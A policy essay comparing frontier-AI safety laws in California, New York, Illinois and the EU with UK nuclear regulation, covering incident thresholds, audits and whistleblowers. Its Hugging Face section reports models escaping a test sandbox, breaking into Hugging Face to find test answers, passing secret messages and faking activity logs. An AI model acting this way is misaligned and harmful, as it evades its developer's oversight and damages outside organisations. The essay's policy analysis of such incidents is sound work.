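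These summaries could be the most valuable documents the states receive, because they can cover models that nobody outside the company has seen yet. But SB 53 does not specify how detailed a summary must be, and does not entitle Cal OES to the assessment behind it. New York may get more information. Its new office can make rules on further reporting, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

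It is not clear how much information California has received. At a hearing on 10 August 2026, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, asked Jonathan Snow of Cal OES whether any reports had come through the portal. According to a CalMatters transcript, he answered that his office was working with OpenAI and Anthropic on their recent incidents, and that OpenAI's had not met the threshold. He did not mention the internal-use summaries in his answer, although SB 53 had been in force for more than seven months.

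The EU's AI Office receives much more from companies that have signed the Code of Practice, including the unredacted framework and the full model report. Under the AI Act, the Commission can also require documents from any provider of a general-purpose model, whether or not it has signed. If the documents do not settle whether the provider complies, or if the Commission is investigating a systemic risk, it can obtain access to the model and have its own staff or independent experts evaluate it. This power is closer to a nuclear inspection than anything in the American laws. It would let officials repeat a developer's tests, but it does not provide for visits to watch the developer's staff at work.

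### The Hugging Face break-in

All three instruments require developers to report serious incidents, but the deadlines differ. California allows 15 days from the discovery of a "critical safety incident". New York State Senate's *Reporting* (2026), the relevant section of the RAISE Act, allows 72 hours from when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. The EU Code's deadlines depend on the type of harm and run from when the company learns that its model was involved: two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm.

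A short deadline makes no difference if the event does not count as an incident. California found this out in July 2026.

KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes a test of how well OpenAI's models could hack, for which the company had switched off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks. The models were in an isolated environment whose only link to the outside was an internal service for fetching software. They found a previously unknown flaw in that service, moved from machine to machine inside OpenAI's network, and reached one with internet access. They inferred that Hugging Face might be storing the answers to their test, and broke into its systems using stolen credentials and other methods.

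The models carried out about 17,600 hacking actions between 9 and 13 July, according to Hugging Face figures in the California State Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026). Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack on its own, days before OpenAI connected the attack with its own test. Mission Local later reported that agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. About 1,200 agents found the message board, and 700 joined the attack.

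Snow told the legislators that this "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. He also acknowledged that the state knew of this and similar incidents only because the companies had chosen to disclose them. The incident fell below the threshold because of how the California Legislature defined a critical safety incident.

| What counts as a critical safety incident | The Hugging Face break-in |
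|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury | No reported theft of OpenAI's weights and no reported injury |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, which means a single incident with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage | No reported harm on that scale |
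| Loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury | OpenAI lost control, but there was no reported injury |
| A model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguable |

Most of the definition depends on injury or enormous damage. A developer does not have to tell the state that a model escaped, broke into a company and took its data if nobody was injured and the damage was below $1 billion.

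The clause on deception is harder to dismiss. Agents that fake their activity logs are, on an ordinary reading, deceiving the developer to defeat its monitoring. The law excludes an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", meaning deception of the developer. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking, so the exclusion does not cover it, although KQED reads the law as expressly excluding this kind of test. The remaining question is whether the episode demonstrated a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI could say that the models were only trying to get some test answers and did limited damage. But a model that can break into another company without human direction seems to make a far worse cyberattack more likely. Cal OES's conclusion is therefore less obvious than it sounded at the hearing. The Assembly's background paper did not help, because its summary of the reporting duty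 mentions death, injury and damage over $1 billion but omits deception.

A spokesperson for Cal OES defended the threshold to Mission Local, saying that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". This is fair, because a small team would learn little from thousands of reports about minor faults. But California's threshold mostly excludes incidents that have not yet caused harm, and a regulator needs to hear about serious near misses to find out that protections are failing before somebody dies. The THORP prosecution was partly about the duty to detect and report leaks, even though that leak had put nobody at risk.

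New York's shorter deadline would probably have changed nothing. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* shows that the state's definition also depends on injury, catastrophic harm or deception, with the same exception for evaluations. The EU Code seems to differ because its five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches expressly covers cyberattacks and does not depend on injury. OpenAI has signed the Code, though lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act applies to a test of this kind.

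Another weakness is that California's 15-day deadline runs from discovery, so it never begins for a developer that never checks its logs. Anthropic searched about 140,000 logs of its own evaluations only after OpenAI's announcement prompted it to look. It found three cases in which its model Claude had broken into the systems of outside organisations. Its witness at the hearing said Claude's instructions had described a test without internet access, but an outside partner's set-up had left the access open.

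Governor Newsom's office has told critics that SB 53 "was designed to be updated". The law requires the Department of Technology to recommend changes every year, but only to the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The yearly recommendations need not cover the definition of a critical safety incident, which the legislature would have to amend. From January 2027, Cal OES must also write a yearly anonymised, aggregated report on the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. If Cal OES keeps to its view of the threshold, its first report can leave out the best-known AI incident of 2026.

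The public will not see the individual reports either, because both states exempt them from public-records requests. California may pass them to legislators and the governor, though CalMatters (2025) noted that those copies may omit whatever companies call trade secrets.

### Outside evaluators

Much of what the public knows about the break-in comes from METR and Redwood Research, two research organisations that OpenAI allowed to investigate. OpenAI's witness told the legislators that the investigation was not a "mark your own homework exercise". The company deserves some credit, since no law required it to allow the investigation and the findings were embarrassing.

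But OpenAI also set the terms. According to Mission Local, the researchers could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May. They agreed not to assess how effective the relevant safeguards were, how far the security failures extended, or how well OpenAI had investigated and fixed the problem. A regulator would need to know these things to judge whether OpenAI's arrangements had been adequate. In October METR separately reported gaps in how OpenAI monitored its internal AI agents.

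An ONR inspector does not have to accept such limits from a licensee. Under the state laws, a developer can impose them or use no outside evaluators. The EU Code goes further than the state laws. A signatory must normally have qualified independent evaluators test its model for systemic risks, though it chooses the evaluators itself. It may go without them if the model is at least as safe as one it has already assessed, or if it has searched in good time and found nobody suitable. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty. Several people have proposed ways to make outside checks more independent.

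### Employees who report a danger

An employee may know about a weakness that no published report mentions. SB 53 forbids developers to retaliate against a "covered employee" who tells the Attorney General, a federal authority or a responsible colleague about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the Act. If the employee sues and shows that reporting contributed to the retaliation, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way even if the employee had not reported anything.

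The protection is strong but covers few people. It applies to employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". That would include the person who runs Birch's tests for dangerous capabilities, but it might not include an engineer who maintains the computers for those tests and notices that a model has tampered with its logs. Contractors would not qualify because the definition is limited to employees. The definition also depends on the term "critical safety incident", and the narrow meaning that kept the Hugging Face break-in out of the state's portal also limits who is protected. Late amendments to the bill reduced the number of people eligible, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025).

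California's general law still protects other employees who report that their employer has broken a law. This would help someone at Birch, which departed from its own framework. It would be much less help to an engineer at Cedar who could see that the fifty-question quiz was worthless, because Cedar apparently broke no law by using it.

SB 53 requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel. The company must send anyone who uses it a monthly update on the investigation, and must show the reports to its officers and directors at least once a quarter. Like the nuclear safety committee, the channel brings bad news to people who can act on it. But SB 53 does not require the directors to tell the state if they decide to do nothing, whereas a nuclear licensee that rejects its committee's advice must tell ONR.

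The New York State Senate's text of the RAISE Act has no section on whistleblowers. New York's general labour law may still protect the engineer at Cedar better than SB 53 would, because it covers workers in any job who reasonably believe they are reporting a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. The EU's AI Act applies the general EU whistleblower directive to reports of breaches of the Act, and the directive also covers contractors and former staff. An engineer in the EU could report the quiz as a breach because it falls short of Article 55.

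### Who would do the judging

SB 53 does not require Cal OES, the Attorney General or the Department of Technology to assess whether the frameworks would work. It also appropriates no money and, unlike the nuclear system, does not make the companies pay for their own supervision.

The state's cybersecurity centre, the part of Cal OES that runs the portal, mainly protects California's networks and infrastructure. Its staff are well placed to understand a break-in, but they may be less equipped to judge whether a trial with novices fairly measures the danger from a biological weapon. Snow told the August hearing that the centre had briefed developers on their reporting duties after the July incidents and was still establishing procedures for responding to extreme AI incidents.

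New York has chosen a structure more like ONR's, with a single office and a source of income. New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) divides the office's costs among large developers in proportionate shares. These need not be a burden. If the office cost $10 million a year and ten developers split it equally, each would pay $1 million, less than 0.2 per cent of the revenue of any company large enough to be covered. The law does not set the office's size or the skills its staff must have. The office will be part of the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers and has experience of cybersecurity, but the office would have to hire people who understand frontier models.

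The EU has the largest of the three bodies. Its AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, including technology specialists, lawyers and economists. Only some of them work on the safety of general-purpose models, because the Office also promotes AI research and the use of AI in industry. A scientific panel of independent experts can also alert the Office to systemic risks. ONR has about five times as many staff as the whole AI Office, and they regulate an industry ONR has known for decades.

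Hiring may be harder than getting funding. ONR's median employee received £87,184 in pay and benefits in 2025/26, which is good for a British public body. Frontier developers pay their researchers many times that and employ a large share of the people who know how to draw out a model's hidden abilities or defeat its filters. The Commission can now ask for access to a model, but it needs some of those people working for it to find out more than the developer has told it.

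## Whether the nuclear comparison is fair

A nuclear licence requires more of a company than SB 53, the RAISE Act or the EU Code does, but this does not show that the AI rules require too little. Britain has run nuclear power stations since the 1950s, while the first prominent frontier safety framework dates from 2023, so a legislator could reasonably think that a duty suited to reactors would work badly for models.

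Two recent reports defend the lighter approach. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), by John Bailey for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can. Singer and colleagues, in a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describe SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later laws. Companies hold most of the expertise, so the law lets them design their own safety practices while the government verifies what they claim.

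### Judging adequacy without a track record

ONR can accept a monthly pump test partly because similar stations test monthly and catch faults in time. An official deciding whether a developer's filter against biological misuse was adequate would have far less evidence. People who might do the checking were also scarce in 2025. Bennett's *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53* (2025) explains that the committee wanted compulsory audits to start only in 2030, to give a "nascent industry" of AI auditors time to grow.

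British nuclear regulators also began without much relevant good practice. Parliament first required nuclear site licences in 1959, two years after a reactor caught fire at Windscale. The Health and Safety Executive did not publish its main account of how much nuclear risk was tolerable until 1988, and the regulator's technical inspection guides date only from the 1990s. Inspectors had to judge plants on the designers' arguments long before they had today's guidance.

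Designers of new kinds of reactor still have this problem. Good practice comes largely from operating experience, which they cannot get without a licence. ONR does not lower the standard for them, so they must support their safety case in other ways, such as building a prototype or bringing the plant into service in stages. An AI developer could similarly release a model to a few hundred vetted users and study what they manage to do with it before releasing it to everyone.

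The nuclear history is an imperfect precedent. Britain's first commercial nuclear stations were few, took years to build and shared a basic design. Their engineers also knew a lot about pumps and pressure vessels from other industries. An AI regulator would have less existing knowledge to draw on and less time to learn.

But a regulator can recognise a bad plan before it can rank the good ones. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, found that nearly all the sets of rules it compared require security measures, such as protecting model weights against unauthorised access, so they largely agree on at least one kind of protection a developer needs. An official could also find that Cedar, the imaginary developer with a fifty-question quiz and no filter, had inadequate arrangements without knowing which of two filters was better. The lack of good practice is therefore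 a reason to apply an adequacy duty cautiously at first, starting with the plainest failures.

### Estimating the chance of a catastrophe

Suppose a power station's normal cooling supply fails once in 100 years, and its emergency pump fails to start once in 1,000 attempts. If the two failures are independent, the reactor loses both about once in 100,000 years. Engineers can base these figures on records of real equipment and look for a single event, such as a flood, that would disable both systems.

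The same calculation for a model that is good at biology would need three figures. The first is the number of people who want to make a pathogen, which nobody knows. The second is the share who would succeed with the model's help, which comes from trials that can be out of date by the time they finish. The third is the chance that the filter stops them, which is not stable because attackers keep trying until something works and can then tell others. A filter that blocks 999 requests in 1,000 may therefore be useless against someone who knows a request that gets through.

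This difference is serious and would be a strong objection to a law that set a maximum probability of catastrophe. It is a weaker objection to a duty to have adequate arrangements, because ONR relies mainly on reasoned argument even at nuclear plants. For instance, nobody can test complex software in every possible state, so a licensee may have to rely on how carefully the supplier developed it and how well similar software has performed.

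A rough estimate can also be enough to settle a particular decision. Take a filter that costs €2 million a year and halves the chance of an attack that would kill 5,000 people. Suppose the regulator values preventing a death at €2 million, and treats a cost as grossly disproportionate once it is more than ten times the benefit. (British law does not set a single multiple.)

| Estimated chance of an attack each year | Yearly benefit of the filter | Cost compared with benefit | Must the developer install it? |
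|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | €50 million | 0.04 times | Yes |
| 1 in 10,000 | €500,000 | 4 times | Yes |

Two experts whose estimates differ by a factor of 100 would still agree about the filter, but they would disagree about withholding the model altogether if that cost €500 million a year. At an estimate of 1 in 100, preventing the attack would be worth €100 million a year, so withholding the model would cost five times the benefit. At 1 in 10,000, it would cost 500 times the benefit, and the developer could refuse.

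Real disagreement about AI is wider than this. Bommasani and colleagues report that some experts think the less established risks, such as AI-enabled biological attacks and loss of control, are decades away, while others expect harm to whole societies within months. An adequacy duty could therefore give fairly clear answers about cheap protections but lead to bitter disputes about expensive ones.

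The calculation also leaves out a difference in how the harm happens. A reactor normally hurts people because something on the licensee's site has gone wrong, whereas a model can contribute to a disaster because a stranger chose to misuse it. A nuclear licensee must ensure that nuclear material on its site injures nobody, and it would be harsh to make a developer answer in the same way for everything the stranger did. But a duty to have adequate arrangements for preventing misuse would make the developer responsible only for its own precautions. Nuclear licensees already have a duty of this kind to keep intruders out.

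### Models that change within months

A developer may release several models in the time a nuclear operator takes to justify one large modification. In his veto of SB 1047, quoted by Bennett, Governor Newsom wrote that any effective framework "needs to keep pace with the technology itself". The American Enterprise Institute gives speed as its main reason for preferring transparency to prescription.

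AI changes quickly, which is a good reason to avoid prescriptive rules. If California had specified in 2024 which questions a developer must ask a model to test its knowledge of biology, the list would now be nearly useless, because Anthropic's models pass most quick tests of that kind. But rapid change is not a reason to avoid laws that set goals. The Robens committee recommended general duties partly because British industry was changing so fast. A duty to have adequate tests can require a quiz one year and a laboratory trial the next without the legislature amending the law.

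The argument is stronger against requiring permission. If a regulator took six months to assess each safety case and a developer produced a new model every two months, three models would be waiting by the time of the first decision. Some of the delay would be worthwhile, but some would keep useful models, and models with better safeguards, from the public. A legislature could avoid this by imposing the adequacy duty without requiring consent for every release. British nuclear licensees likewise need ONR's consent only for the steps ONR selects.

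The speed of AI development is also a problem for anyone who wants to wait for better evidence. By the time legislators have studied the reports on one generation of models and passed a law, developers will have moved on to another. Singer and colleagues warn that delay could leave society vulnerable, but they also fear that acting too early could entrench bad policy.

### Uncertainty for companies and discretion for officials

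A company that the law requires to be "adequate" may not know whether it has broken the law until an official tells it. To be safe, it might spend too much or give up a useful product. The official might also use the word's vagueness to favour one company or punish another.

Coglianese and Lazer take this problem seriously and add that vagueness can help companies too. If a rule requires only an "appropriate" procedure, inspectors may struggle to enforce it without being arbitrary, and some may read every ambiguity in the company's favour. Making the rule more specific reduces both dangers but takes away the flexibility that made it attractive. They offer no formula for how detailed a rule should be.

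In the first year of a new duty, an AI developer would lack the court decisions and published guidance that help British employers, so it would be unfair to fine it heavily for misjudging a borderline case. A regulator could publish its expectations first and normally order improvements before seeking a penalty, as ONR often does.

Officials still have discretion even though the law does not require safety frameworks to be adequate. In June 2026, for example, they forced Anthropic to withdraw two models. Under an adequacy duty, a company could at least argue in court that it had met the standard. The uncertainty of such a duty is a real drawback, but large developers can evidently tolerate it, since Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all signed the EU Code, which already contains vague terms such as "state-of-the-art".

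### Publishing first and setting standards later

The most thoughtful defence of SB 53 accepts that the law's requirements are light and treats them as a first step. Bommasani and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma", a term they take from an international scientific report. Safety measures adopted on thin evidence may turn out to be useless, but by the time the evidence is strong it may be too late to act. They propose policies that produce evidence, such as requirements to publish, report incidents and let outsiders test models.

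The histories of tobacco and oil support requiring more than publication. By the 1950s, strong evidence showed that smoking caused lung cancer, and tobacco companies' own research confirmed the harm, but the companies told the public that the matter was uncertain. The first American warning on cigarette packets, in 1966, said only that smoking "may be hazardous", and weak federal rules displaced stronger state rules. Oil companies behaved similarly. Researchers at ExxonMobil predicted global warming with 63 to 83 per cent accuracy while the company publicly called such projections speculative.

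Bommasani and colleagues conclude from the tobacco case that transparency alone is insufficient and that someone independent must verify companies' claims, though they do not accuse AI developers of behaving as tobacco companies did. SB 53 adopted the publication requirement but dropped the compulsory audits, so it requires less than that reasoning calls for. Singer and colleagues write that the "trust but verify" approach empowers government bodies to verify companies' claims. This describes the approach's aim better than it describes the powers of California's officials.

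Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, gives a less flattering explanation, that the technology industry's lobbying weakened the bill. Both explanations can be true, since a governor can sincerely want evidence first and also find that position convenient when powerful companies oppose anything stronger. But the lobbying is a reason not to assume that every omission from SB 53 was a considered judgement about evidence.

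California has since begun to move beyond requiring transparency. On 18 November 2026, less than eleven months after SB 53 took effect, the state published recommendations that it set baseline standards itself instead of leaving them to companies. The governor's office announcement, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), cites dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped from tests and exploited weaknesses in outside systems.

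Supporters of requiring transparency first could fairly call this a success, since the state gathered evidence and then proposed standards. But little of that evidence seems to have come from the law, since the companies disclosed the Hugging Face break-in and similar incidents voluntarily. The dilemma also remained unresolved until the models had done some harm, though fortunately the harm was small.

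SB 53 would probably have produced more evidence if it had required developers to justify their safety measures as well as describe them. Under the law, Cedar can report that it uses a quiz with a certain pass mark. If it also had to explain why passing that quiz makes a model safe enough, officials and scientists could examine its argument. If the purpose of the law is to learn, it is hard to see why it should leave out such explanations. Someone can support this requirement without wanting a powerful regulator. The Foundation for American Innovation's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* proposes that developers publish safety cases that need no official approval, so that the public and scientists can evaluate them and offer feedback.

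### When management-based regulation suits a risk

The AI laws might still make sense if requiring companies to plan were enough to make them safer. Some evidence about this comes from other industries, along with a theory of when planning requirements should improve safety.

Coglianese and Lazer argue that the right kind of regulation depends on how easily a regulator can measure the result it cares about and how similar the regulated companies are. If the result is easy to measure, as with smoke from a chimney, the regulator can set a limit and let companies decide how to meet it. If companies are alike and their technology is stable, it can prescribe the same equipment for all of them. Management-based regulation makes most sense when neither condition holds, because then the companies know much more than the regulator about what will work.

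Frontier AI fits that description well, because a year without a catastrophe gives an official little evidence of whether a model was safe, and developers' methods differ and change quickly. On this theory, California, New York and the EU were right to make companies plan.

The theory also predicts when companies will plan badly. Coglianese and Lazer imagine a firm that sees a 10 per cent chance that a study of its operations will reveal a way to save $1 million. The study is worth $100,000 to the firm, which will pay for it if it costs less than that. Now suppose there is also a 10 per cent chance that the study will reveal a measure that benefits only the public, and that the regulator will then make the firm spend $2 million on it. The expected value of the study falls to minus $100,000, so the firm is better off not doing the study.

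Developers can face the same incentive. A trial with novices costs money and may show that a model needs an expensive filter, while a quiz is cheap and less likely to reveal a problem. SB 53 requires Cedar to have a plan and follow it, but lets Cedar choose one that avoids tests likely to reveal problems. Coglianese and Lazer conclude that when companies have little private reason to plan well or to carry out their plans, the regulator must be able to evaluate both the planning and the implementation. If it cannot evaluate the planning, companies will probably adopt the plans that cost them least.

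Developers have published better frameworks than this theory would predict if money were their only motive. None of the frameworks relies on a fifty-question quiz, for example. Concern for their reputation, the convictions of their staff and fear of lawsuits push developers toward better plans. But those pressures existed before SB 53, and they will be weakest at the companies that most need regulating.

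### Evidence from toxic chemicals and food

The best evidence on planning laws comes from American factories. Massachusetts requires companies that use large quantities of toxic chemicals to study that use and plan how to reduce it. The companies do not have to carry out their plans or show them to the public. Even so, according to a survey that Coglianese and Lazer cite, about 80 per cent of facilities reported completing at least some of the projects they had identified. The result is encouraging, but the facilities were reporting on themselves, one small project was enough to count, and some might have done the work without a law.

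Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, used a stronger design. Fourteen states adopted planning laws for toxic chemicals in the 1990s, so she could compare plants covered by these laws with plants that were not. Using several years of data on just over 31,000 manufacturing plants, she found that the covered plants reduced their total toxic releases by more. They were also more likely to cut pollution at its source, for example by using less of a chemical.

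*The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* compared states that adopted pollution-prevention programmes at different times, and also found strong evidence that the programmes could affect toxic releases. But it notes that plants report their own releases, so the figures may rise or fall depending on how well regulators can verify them.

These results count in favour of the AI laws, because they suggest that making companies study a problem can change what they do, even when nobody sets a limit on the result. There are three reasons to expect less from SB 53, though. First, a factory that uses less of a chemical often saves money, whereas a developer that adds a filter pays for it and may annoy customers. Second, in Massachusetts a planner authorised by the state must certify each plan, and the state's regulations require "a good faith and reasonable effort" to find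 ways to reduce toxic chemicals. SB 53 has no equivalent of either requirement. Finally, a moderate average improvement is valuable when thousands of factories each pollute a little, but less reassuring when one bad plan among a handful of developers could contribute to a catastrophe.

Coglianese and Nash are similarly guarded in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*. They think management-based strategies should be used more, but doubt that the results will be significant or reliable enough for these strategies to become the main way to protect the environment.

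American meat regulation shows how test limits can supplement a rule that requires companies to write plans. The Department of Agriculture requires meat plants to have hazard plans, and in 1996 it also set limits for *E. coli* and *Salmonella*. Testing alone was not enough, because inspectors can sample only some of the meat and plants must sometimes ship it before the laboratory results arrive. But the limits gave the department a needed check on plans that looked good on paper, since an official audit in 2002 found that its inspectors typically lacked the expertise to evaluate them. Similarly, the power to judge frameworks would not help an AI regulator that could not hire people able to judge them.

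### The Nimrod safety case

A duty to justify safety can produce worthless documents. On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in mid-air, probably because fuel had reached a hot pipe. It crashed, killing all 14 people on board.

The Nimrod's safety case, which BAE Systems had prepared for the Ministry of Defence, should have identified this danger. Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led the official review, condemned the safety case in *The Nimrod Review* (2009). The people involved had assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for some 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork. BAE had left about 40 per cent of the hazards open and about 30 per cent unclassified. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, supported the work without reading BAE's reports.

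AI developers could easily make the same mistake. A company that has released ten models without disaster may start the eleventh safety case already assuming that the model is safe. It is under more commercial pressure to reach that conclusion than BAE was, and a long document full of test results could hide the weakness of the case from the company's own managers. Requiring a safety case would then give the public unwarranted confidence.

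Haddon-Cave still did not recommend abolishing safety cases. He wanted them to be shorter, easier to understand and written by people close to the aircraft, and he proposed calling them "risk cases" so that the people writing them would look for danger instead of trying to prove the aircraft safe. He also recommended a more independent regulator for military aviation. The Ministry of Defence had operated the aircraft, commissioned its safety case and overseen its airworthiness, so it had no outside body like ONR to reject the result. The crash is therefore a stronger warning against letting a developer approve its own safety case than against requiring one.

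### The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce

A regulator can also demand too much. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce, led by the economist John Fingleton, concluded that Britain had become the most expensive place in the world to build nuclear projects. It partly blamed excessive caution among regulators and companies.

The adequacy duty helps explain how this can happen. An inspector who accepts a thin safety case may be blamed for an accident, but few people will notice if the inspector asks for another unnecessary study. The licensee may find it cheaper to write the study than to argue. Requests that each look reasonable can therefore add up to far too much work. Even a cost-benefit test does not prevent this if it leaves out the cost of the analysis.

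An AI regulator might be even more cautious than a nuclear one, since it would have less experience and the possible disasters would be as bad or worse. The harms would include delays to models that help scientists find drugs or programmers fix security flaws. Large developers could also handle the paperwork more easily than new competitors, although a revenue threshold like California's would protect the smallest.

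The British government has accepted all the Taskforce's recommendations and is trying to correct excessive caution without letting nuclear operators decide for themselves what is adequate. It can attempt this partly because decades of operating records show where regulators have demanded more than was necessary for safety. Nobody has comparable records for frontier models, so an AI regulator would find it much harder to tell an excessive demand from a necessary one.

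## Proposals to require that frameworks be adequate

California, New York and several advocacy groups have produced rules or proposals that could help add the missing standard of adequacy. These range from a rule that New York officials might write next year to a requirement that every new model be licensed.

### New York's power to make rules

New York's new office in the Department of Financial Services may adopt rules "as needed" to implement the RAISE Act. Under the New York State Senate bill, it may also consider further reporting or publication requirements that would promote safety and transparency, such as providing information after a critical safety incident, sharing plans and protocols, and sending frameworks to the office.

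If the office adopted a rule in 2027 requiring every framework to be adequate, it could argue that the Act already makes developers describe how they review the adequacy of their mitigations, so the rule only defines "adequacy". It could also argue that the list of examples is expressly not exhaustive.

Cedar, the imaginary developer with the fifty-question quiz, would probably defeat this rule in court. The open-ended list covers other kinds of reporting and publication, not a standard of safety. The same bill removed the original Act's ban on unreasonable risk, so a judge would be reluctant to let officials restore something like it. Even if the rule survived, breaking a rule is not one of the Act's four main grounds for a penalty, so the Attorney General would have to argue that an inadequate framework was not a "compliant document".

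The office would have a much stronger legal basis for requiring explanations. It could make each developer explain why its tests would detect a dangerous capability, and why its protections would be enough if they did. Cedar would then have to defend its quiz in writing. A developer that refused could face a penalty, because the Act punishes failure to send a required document, and so could one that gave a misleading answer. A truthful but weak answer would break no rule. However, the office must report every year from January 2028 and may recommend changes to the Act, and a collection of weak answers would be good evidence that the Act should be stricter.

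California's officials cannot do even this much. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the legislature removed a provision giving the Attorney General rulemaking power from SB 53 before passing it.

### Voluntary verification in California

On 9 September 2026, Governor Newsom signed two laws on outside checking. SB 813 creates "independent verification organizations", auditors that the state recognises as experts in assessing AI risks. AB 1405 regulates AI auditors more generally.

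The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025) describes an early version of the bill that would have protected developers from civil claims over harm caused by a model if a private body had certified the model. By June 2026 the bill instead proposed a state commission that would write two sets of standards. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), the minimum standards would have covered compliance with existing state law. The "advanced" standards would have covered the adequacy of a developer's protections and whether the remaining risk was appropriate.

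That version came close to the nuclear idea of adequacy only in the advanced standards, which would have been voluntary. Technology trade associations opposed the bill, and the final Act includes neither the commission nor its standards.

The final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) requires California's Government Operations Agency to publish criteria for choosing verifiers by 1 January 2028. An applicant must show its qualifications and propose its own benchmarks, metrics and methods. A developer may pay its verifier, but the payment cannot depend on the result. To help identify standards, the agency must also set up working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing companies.

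No developer has to use a verifier. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, calls it a "voluntary flexible framework". The main incentive to use one is that an audit that follows a standard identified under the Act is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a claim in court that a model caused harm. Alder, with its demanding framework, might pay for an audit to show a jury. Cedar could decline, or look for the verifier with the least demanding methods.

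AB 1405 deals with the honesty of auditors. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the agency must open a public register by 1 January 2029, and from that date only auditors on it may sell or conduct a "covered" AI audit. SB 813 uses the term for an audit of the internal controls and processes that a company needs to comply with state law. Auditors may not have a financial interest that would impair their independence, or seek a job with the company during the audit. An earlier draft would have barred them from taking such a job for a year afterwards. The agency can investigate misconduct and remove an auditor from the register.

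These rules make it harder to buy a favourable report, which matters if audits become compulsory, but they do not set a safety standard for the auditor to apply.

### Compulsory audits in Illinois

Illinois went further in July 2026 with SB 315, which makes audits compulsory but is otherwise much like the California and New York laws. From 1 January 2028, each large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor every year to assess whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the Act, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

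The auditor may see everything reasonably necessary for the work, including the unredacted framework, though the developer can require the auditor to read documents on the developer's premises and can restrict note-taking. In the report, the auditor must describe and explain any material departure from the Act, recommend ways to comply better, and assess the developer's internal controls. The developer has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

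The Act requires a developer to follow its own framework, so the auditor has to check this too. It would find that Dogwood skipped its quiz and that Birch gave its outside testers one week instead of the promised four, which the public might otherwise never have learned. But Cedar gave the quiz and added the line to its terms of service, so the auditor could give it a clean report. Cedar could then advertise that it had passed an independent safety audit, and few customers would ask what the audit had covered.

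The law firm Akerman compares the Illinois law to securities regulation, which makes companies disclose facts and leaves investors to judge them. Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, attacked the audit requirement as "all liability and no standards", according to Gadget Review's *America's Toughest AI Safety Law Just Passed in Illinois*. The group is right that the requirement lacks safety standards, but adding one would answer the complaint better than dropping the audit. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill.

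| | Must a developer use it? | Standard the auditor applies | Effect on Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|
| California: SB 813 | No | Metrics and methods that the verifier proposes to the state | None, unless Cedar volunteers |
| California: AB 1405 | No; it regulates the auditors | For covered audits, what state law requires of the company's controls | None, because the quiz apparently breaks no state law |
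| Illinois: SB 315 | Yes, every year from 2028 | Substantial compliance with the Act, including the developer's own framework | Probably a clean report |

### California's recommendations of November 2026

Newsom ordered a review of California's AI safety laws in September 2026, after models escaped from tests and broke into other companies' systems that summer. The Government Operations Agency published the review, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, on 18 November. Four outside experts advised the agency, including Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Rob Reich of Stanford. The recommendations would bind developers only if enacted into law.

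The most important proposal is that the state should set baseline standards for AI companies instead of letting them set their own. According to the Governor of California's announcement, companies would also have to undergo independent testing and verification while they train, develop and deploy their models. A company could no longer pass just by keeping its own promises, because the verifier would also measure it against the state's standards.

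The proposal's effect would depend on whether its standards were prescriptive, such as a compulsory trial with novices, or goal-setting, such as a duty to have tests good enough to detect dangerous help with biology. Under a goal-setting standard, officials would have to judge whether each test was good enough. The proposal also covers all AI companies, whereas SB 53 requires a framework only from the largest. The standards would therefore have to vary with the risk, since a firm that makes a chatbot for dentists should not need a trial with novices.

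The agency also recommends wider reporting of incidents and a requirement that companies have verified plans for containing a model and shutting it down. In an emergency, the state could order the immediate shutdown of a dangerous model. The Future of Privacy Forum reports that critics of SB 1047 called its shutdown requirement technically infeasible and a barrier to publishing models openly. The objection is strongest for models that anyone can download, because the developer can't shut down other people's copies. It is much weaker for models that run only on the developer's computers, as many of the most capable ones do.

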